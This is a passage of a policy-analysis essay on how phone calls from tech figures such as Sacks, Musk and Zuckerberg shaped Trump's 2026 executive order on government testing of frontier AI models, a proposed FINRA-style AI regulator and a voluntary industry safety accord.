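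This dispute is unlikely to have caused the shelving, because the June order left the agencies' roles almost unchanged. If Trump had objected to those roles, he would presumably have changed them. The dispute also seems to have continued after he signed the order. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios, raised reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

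The dispute may still have helped the callers by delaying the order. If the agencies had agreed in early May, Trump might have signed an order before companies saw its details and before Sacks had any reason to call.

### The pressure to sign

Trump also had reasons to go ahead. Kahn reported that Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the order. The week before the planned signing, OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government".

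This support matters because Anthropic and OpenAI had the most capable hacking models and would probably have been the first to face a review. They also knew what government testing involved. MeriTalk reports that both had signed testing agreements with CAISI in August 2024, which CAISI later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Given the two companies' support, Trump could not have believed that the whole industry opposed the order unless he had heard only from its opponents.

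Some of Trump's supporters wanted far more than the draft offered. The letter signed by Steve Bannon and more than 60 others came from Humans First, a conservative group. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that the group sent it to Trump on a Friday, and that the signatories included about three dozen church leaders. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), published on Monday 18 May, quotes the letter's central demand for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models before companies deploy them. The letter compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public.

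Signing the voluntary May draft would not have satisfied these people. Their letter may even have helped Sacks, who was warning that a voluntary system could become mandatory. Three days before the planned signing, a well-known part of Trump's base had publicly asked for a mandatory one. There is no report that Sacks mentioned the letter to Trump.

Polls suggested that most Republican voters were closer to Bannon than to Sacks. The poll most often linked to the cancelled order came from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. *National Tracking Poll* (ARI, 2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked about a similar plan. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll of voters of all parties.

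| Sponsor | Who answered, and when | What the poll asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Republican voters. Released 22 May. Kahn gives no sample size | Kahn paraphrases two questions: whether the government should test AI models for safety before release, and whether it should be able to block models that threaten national security | 79% in favour of testing, 87% in favour of the power to block |
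| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 750 Republican voters, 8 to 10 May, with a margin of error of 4 points | Whether they supported a plan "President Trump is considering" to let the government test advanced AI for national security risks before release | 76% in favour |
| Fox News | Registered voters. Published 28 May | How urgent it is for the government to address AI regulation | 77% "extremely" or "very" urgent |

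The wording probably raised some of these numbers. More Republicans supported blocking models than testing them, probably because the blocking question specifies a threat to national security, and few people will defend releasing a model described that way. ARI's question attached Trump's name to the plan, which would make Republicans more likely to approve of it. Both sponsors also campaign for AI safeguards. Fox News does not, and most voters in its poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

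The Future of Life Institute poll and the Bannon letter aren't independent signs of pressure. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek, who works for the institute, among the letter's signatories. The institute published its poll results the day after Trump cancelled the ceremony, so they can't have influenced his decision unless he saw them early. Voters already held the opinions the poll measured, but they had no deadline and no particular interest in a 90-day window, whereas the people who objected to the order could say precisely what they wanted changed.

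### What the window could have cost xAI

Musk had an unusually large financial interest that week in how investors saw his AI business. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) explains that xAI had merged with the social network X, and SpaceX had then bought the combined company. SpaceX published the paperwork for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on Wednesday 20 May, the day the White House sent its invitations. Bloomberg's *What to Know About the SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted to raise at least $75 billion, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

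SpaceX was selling itself to investors largely as an AI company. It put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). It reported a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion for 2025, then lost another $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

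SpaceX warned in its *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, that governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as too disruptive, and that this could harm the company's ability to "develop, deploy, or commercialize" the technology. It also reported $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March and acknowledged that some of its AI competitors had more money. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) lists laws in the European Union, California and New York among the risks that SpaceX named for xAI, and a federal review would have added to those risks.

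None of this shows how much the review window would have cost. SpaceX's warning about restrictions is general and gives no figure. If a review had held back a new xAI model for 90 days, the company could have kept selling the old one, so it would have lost the additional sales from the better model during that time. The effect on the share price could have been larger, because investors were paying for rapid growth.

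The order could also have helped xAI. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's next models were above the order's threshold for hacking ability and xAI's was below it, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to wait while xAI released its model freely. On 21 May Musk could not have known whether xAI's model would be above the threshold, because the agencies had not yet set it.

xAI had just signed a testing agreement with CAISI, which makes Musk's motive even harder to determine. According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so that it can see what they can do, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

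Having accepted all this two weeks earlier, xAI could hardly object in principle to officials seeing its models early, though it could still object to waiting up to 90 days or to the NSA's role. xAI also had less to gain from the order because the agreement already let it work with the government on terms it had negotiated. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, one of the order's supporters. According to Nusca, SpaceX had agreed in early May to give Anthropic access to its Colossus 1 supercomputer, so a setback for Anthropic was no longer entirely good for Musk.

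### Meta's and Sacks's interests

The harm to Meta is even harder to estimate. Meta earns most of its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, so a late model would do less direct damage to its income than to that of a company that mainly sells access to its models. But Meta was spending heavily to catch up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and to do that it needed to release improvements quickly. Meta was not part of the testing agreements of August 2024 or May 2026. If it had no similar arrangement, the May draft would have been a bigger change for Meta than for the other four companies on the guest list.

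Sacks invested in companies that used AI models, though he did not build models himself. The NPR story reports that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI at the end of 2025. He kept them while working at the White House under ethics waivers, which allow officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks answered that he had sold holdings worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers.

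Sacks sold his stakes in Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta, along with other holdings. Unless he bought them back after leaving the White House in March, he did not stand to profit, when he spoke to Trump, from any advantage the cancellation gave either company. Most of the companies he still had stakes in were probably too small to build a model that the review would cover. The order might have made them wait longer for the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but their competitors would have had to wait too. His financial motive was therefore fairly weak.

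His stated views explain his opposition better. The week before the planned signing, he told Fox Business that "the real issue is not what the American labs do", because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. He wanted the country to strengthen its defences in the meantime. Someone who believed that would have liked the draft's section on protecting government networks and seen little use in reviewing American models. He could also have held that view partly because it suited his investments, but outsiders can't tell whether he did.

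Financial interest is a poor guide to who opposed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most to lose from a delay to new models, but they supported the order. Musk might have gained if the order had slowed his rivals, yet several reports listed him among its opponents.

The callers' access to Trump doesn't prove that he did what they wanted, either. *Silicon override* describes Musk, Sacks and the major AI companies as key political donors who could be central to the Republican Party's future fundraising, which gives Trump a reason to take their calls whatever he thinks of their arguments. Even when Sacks worked in the White House, he had to argue several times for the December 2025 order against state AI laws before Trump signed it. NPR reports that the idea was shelved on the first few attempts.

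## The June signing and the September calls

Two later episodes are better evidence of what the callers could get from Trump than donations or access. The order he had refused came back within 12 days, and he signed it. In August and September 2026, Zuckerberg and Musk spoke to him about a different plan to oversee AI, which did not go ahead.

### How the order came back

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross kept working on the order after Trump refused it. On 26 May Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that a faction reportedly including Bessent still wanted it signed, though they would not guess whether the faction would succeed. It had some advantages, since the big companies had already seen the text and Trump had told Politico that he would approve an order once it was "done properly".

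Axios reported that White House staff and Sacks discussed the order with Trump on Monday 1 June. This gave the drafters a chance to respond to Sacks, who had reportedly made his case to the president on 21 May without their knowledge.

Newsday reported that Trump signed the order the next day without a ceremony. The signing came as a surprise, because people in the technology industry had told Axios that negotiations were still going on that morning. The White House may have intended this, since in May opponents had known from the invitations how long they had to stop the order. A quiet signing also avoided any worry about which chief executives would attend. No official has given either reason.

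According to one Axios source, Sacks won a 30-day window, a voluntary system, and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models in the negotiations. Only the 30-day window changed the text in any important way. The May draft was already voluntary, so Sacks was defending that provision against people who wanted to make the reviews mandatory. Axios did not say who they were or how close they came to succeeding. The May draft also used the same category, covered frontier models, that the order uses to limit the review to advanced models.

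Sacks presented the result as a success too, calling the 30-day window "a game changer" in his 2 June post. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), described the signing as "the AI industry's latest victory". But the officials who had wanted an order in May now had one that was nearly the same as the one Trump had cancelled.

### A veto, a bargain or a delay

Sacks had asked for a shorter window before 21 May, when officials briefed him on the draft, but the drafters kept it at 90 days. After his call to Trump, they cut it to 30. The industry had asked for 14, so the drafters conceded 60 of the 76 days in dispute, or almost four fifths. They had refused him the same change two weeks earlier, which is the best evidence that the call increased his influence.

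It isn't conclusive evidence, because the drafters might have shortened the window even if Sacks had stayed out of the June talks. Trump had complained in public about "certain aspects" of the draft, so his staff had to change something before bringing it back, and the number of days was the easiest thing to change. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly wanted a shorter window as well.

Sacks had a veto if Trump would not sign without his agreement. The June signing doesn't show whether Trump would have signed without it, because Sacks agreed. The drafters evidently preferred bargaining with Sacks to finding out. Sacks also had reason to settle, since the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary and two of the leading AI companies all supported an order, and he could have lost by holding out. He accepted a text that left most of his reported objections unanswered. He seems to have had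 bargaining power, but not the power to stop an order for good.

The delay mattered little. Trump's signature started a 60-day deadline for the agencies to design the review, so the 12-day wait moved that deadline from 20 July to 1 August. Companies also did not wait for the government before fixing software. On the day of the signing, Semafor reported, Anthropic said that another 150 organisations in 15 countries would get access to Mythos. The May calls are worth studying mainly because the shorter window lasted.

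All of this concerns Sacks, and the Axios account of the June talks names neither Musk nor Zuckerberg. If their calls on the afternoon of 21 May had persuaded Trump to shelve the draft, his staff would have had good reason to get their agreement before trying again, but no report describes such an effort. Meta or xAI may still have been among the companies following the negotiations.

### A regulator on the Wall Street model

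The second episode began in July, when Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind proposed in an essay that the United States set up a standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve changes to its rules.

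White House officials took up the idea and wanted the new body to test advanced models for risks before wide release. Such testing would have gone beyond the role of FINRA, the body's template, which plays almost no part in approving new investment products, as 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026), a Chinese news account, notes.

Sacks preferred something closer to the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade group, which runs a voluntary ratings system. On his podcast he mocked the FINRA plan, saying it would leave models "lined up in a queue", according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He also said Musk backed his version. Musk did not respond when reporters asked him about it, according to *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普* by the Chinese financial journalist 张.

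The industry would have run either body. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, concludes that the White House was arguing about how much self-regulation to have. She also describes a pattern in which binding reviews "come back voluntary" after industry contact. The May order does not fit that pattern well, because the draft Trump refused was already voluntary.

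In mid-August, senior officials presented the FINRA plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the week of 17 August, Trump and Zuckerberg discussed it by phone. Politico and Business Insider reported the call at the start of September, citing two sources. A senior White House official with direct knowledge of the conversation said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. The other source said that Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg had not asked him to change his position but had only argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's approach to AI. Meta declined to comment.

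Both descriptions could be accurate, since someone who dislikes a plan but expects it to go ahead might ask for friendly appointees. The second is more favorable to Zuckerberg and probably came from someone closer to him. Retellings blurred the difference, as they had in May. The News International attributed its whole account to the White House official, including the details that came from the other source. According to Constantin's headline, Zuckerberg called Trump, but the only source known to have said who placed the call said that Trump did.

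Zuckerberg's own opinion is easier to establish because he published it. In an August essay, by 张's account, he wrote that any policy that delayed a model's release, even by a month, would seriously endanger America's lead over China. The June order has a one-month window, which Sacks had praised for not causing delays, so Zuckerberg's opposition to delay in August went further than Sacks's had in June. He would presumably have disliked a 90-day window in May, regardless of what he said to Trump about it or when.

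The plan survived his August call. On 4 September, according to 张, White House officials were still discussing it.

### The September calls

On 17 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had each raised objections to the plan with Trump in recent weeks. Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Two South Korean journalists summarised the report the next morning. 권 (2026), in *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산*, writes that the three men blocked the body. The headline of 정 (2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, makes a similar claim, but the text says only that they voiced their concerns and that the plan then did not go ahead.

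The retellings also disagree about how the men reached Trump. 정's Korean account says each met him separately over several weeks. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, an article on an investment site, says they were "working the phones" the week before. Duprey's timing would exclude Zuckerberg's August conversation, so 정's timing fits the earlier reporting better. The phrase "the September calls" is therefore a little loose, since at least one conversation may have taken place in August and others may have been face to face.

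In May, Sacks and the technology leaders had reportedly warned Trump about licensing and China. Now the three men argued that an industry-run regulator would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading AI developers. They had an obvious interest in saying so, because Meta and Musk's xAI competed with those companies. Huang was also Musk's supplier, since Musk had told investors in August that he would build exclusively on Nvidia's chips. But the argument has some merit. FINRA's board includes representatives of the firms it regulates, and if an AI regulator had worked the same way, the companies with the most expertise could easily have written the rules for everyone else.

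Musk had publicly backed slowing AI down that same month. That is consistent with opposing this body, because someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still not want his competitors to decide the pace. His opposition is therefore poor evidence that he opposes every restraint on AI. According to 정, Zuckerberg had recently argued that AI companies already had enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology, and he opposed a uniform slowdown.

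None of these accounts includes a denial from Musk, Meta or Nvidia. That doesn't confirm the story, because short summaries often leave out a company's response. In May, Musk and Meta publicly disputed the claim that they had spoken to Trump before he made his decision. In September, nobody could have said they spoke to him too late to influence the plan, because it was under discussion for weeks.

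It is less clear that the three men changed Trump's mind. By mid-September he was already saying that slowing AI development would help China and that the government's existing powers were enough. Wiles and Bessent wanted more oversight, Sacks was telling Trump to keep it to a minimum, and Trump's remarks were much closer to Sacks's position. The three men may have persuaded him or given him more reasons to reject a plan he did not like. He still had some interest in oversight, as the Otago Daily Times' *Trump considers creating committee to oversee AI sector* (2026) reported at the end of the month.

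### Zuckerberg's accord

Twelve days after the Journal's story, Trump and the heads of several AI companies agreed over lunch at the White House on a voluntary pact that Zuckerberg had drafted. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), drawing on the reporting, traces the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the lunch. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

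This story is much better sourced than the accounts of any of the calls. Semafor got it from one person familiar with the matter and confirmed it with two others, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. Two of those five said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, so Zuckerberg was the main author but not the only one. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

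Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now uses for AI), companies that train frontier models should have four layers of checks (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. A separate internal team makes sure that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

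The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reads this as a declaration that the job was done, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but stressed that it was only "a start". Zuckerberg also called it a start, and the accord's text leaves room for turning the measures into law later.

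The FINRA plan would have had one outside body test every company's models before wide release. Under the accord, each company needs an outside auditor, but no common regulator has to examine a model before the public gets it. That is much closer to what Sacks had wanted in August. Within about six weeks, Zuckerberg had gone from criticising the government's plan on the phone to writing a text that the president signed. That shows more influence than just getting a ceremony cancelled, though he was offering Trump something that Trump already wanted.

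### Policy by phone call

Frazier and Rozenshtein had written *AI Governance by Phone Call* about the cancelled signing while the order's future was still open. People who work on public policy like to say that policy is personnel, meaning that decisions depend on who holds the jobs. Frazier and Rozenshtein added that policy is also personal. Without action by Congress, they wrote, AI policy would remain "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last".

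They mainly complained that the government had no reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, when the next three years might decide how the technology developed. They did not think White House disorganisation alone explained the episode. Trump's refusal of such a mild order also suggested to them that this administration would accept nothing stronger than a voluntary system, which they thought should have been the minimum. If a serious AI-aided attack came later, they expected the White House to improvise under pressure and overreach.

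The later episodes support the complaint about process better than the line about the last caller. Taken literally, that line means Zuckerberg's August call should have ended the FINRA plan, because he spoke to Trump after officials had briefed him. But the plan had not been dropped more than two weeks later. In June, the drafters and Sacks discussed the order with Trump on the same day, and he signed a compromise. The prediction about improvised overreach came true ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

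Presidents may consult whomever they choose, and one who heard only from his own staff would be badly informed about an industry that changes every few months. Frazier and Rozenshtein do not dispute Trump's right to take a call. They object that on 21 May a single conversation could undo weeks of work before the people who had done it could respond. The advice also came partly from people whose companies the policy would affect, which is a reason to have someone without a stake present for such calls.

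Another, stronger reply is that the aides won, so a phone call did not settle the matter. They wanted an order in May, and by 2 June they had one, with the classified benchmark, the National Security Agency's role and the Treasury clearinghouse intact. But to get it they brought Sacks into the negotiations, although he no longer had a White House job, and gave him most of what he had asked for on the length of the window. He had a say because he had shown in May that leaving him out was risky, though no rule gave him one.

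The drafters' own process was also flawed, because they had reportedly taken the May draft to the companies without the usual review by other departments. If more of the government had examined it, somebody might have raised the objection to the 90-day period in time for the drafters to address it. The lack of process that Frazier and Rozenshtein criticised had therefore hurt the order before Sacks called.

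They proposed legislation because an act of Congress is much harder to reverse with a phone call than an executive order is. So far Congress has played a smaller part than they hoped. Reporting on the September accord mentions the Speaker of the House mainly for sitting next to Zuckerberg at dinner.

### Reading back to 21 May

The events of September do not prove what happened in May. Two of the same men spoke to Trump and another plan for AI oversight failed, but the circumstances were very different.

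| Episode | How far the plan had got | Who reportedly spoke to Trump | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May, postponement | Finished text, ceremony hours away | Sacks and unnamed industry leaders | Trump called off the signing |
| 21 May, shelving | Finished text, no date for signing | Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives | One source says Trump told staff the order could not move forward |
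| 1 June | Revised text | White House staff and Sacks | Trump signed the next day |
| Week of 17 August | Proposal under discussion | Zuckerberg | Officials went on discussing the plan |
| By 17 September | Proposal under discussion | Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, separately | The plan did not go ahead |

June is the more useful comparison for judging how much Sacks's call on 21 May mattered. Less than two weeks after it, the same people were arguing about almost the same text, and the drafters treated his opposition as something they had to overcome. They probably wouldn't have done that if they thought the call had been irrelevant. They may have misjudged its importance, but they knew Trump and had spent the days since the call working out what had gone wrong.

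The September calls show that Musk and Zuckerberg could get Trump's attention and were willing to use it against an AI regulator. This weakens one reason for doubting the May reports, which was that such lobbying seemed unlikely. It doesn't affect the case against their having caused the postponement, which is that their calls came on Thursday afternoon, too late to have influenced it. The timing does not rule them out as an influence on the shelving, and the September calls make that influence somewhat more plausible. But they may have lobbied harder in September because the events of May had shown them that it could work.

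If the second source is right, Trump called Zuckerberg in August to ask about a plan that his own officials had just presented. That fits what Tripp Mickle of the New York Times said about 21 May, when Trump reportedly called Zuckerberg and other executives himself. Together, the two reports make it more likely that Trump also initiated the May conversation with Zuckerberg, and that he wanted opinions on a decision he was still making or had just made.

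The accounts of the later episodes also rely on anonymous officials on either side of the same dispute. Journalists have much more reason to write about a call when a plan collapses afterwards than when nothing changes, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often calls work. The News International and 张 both recalled in September that Sacks had stopped the May order with a single call, which made Zuckerberg's conversation look like the latest in a series. Treating the September accounts as confirmation of the May story therefore partly counts that story twice.
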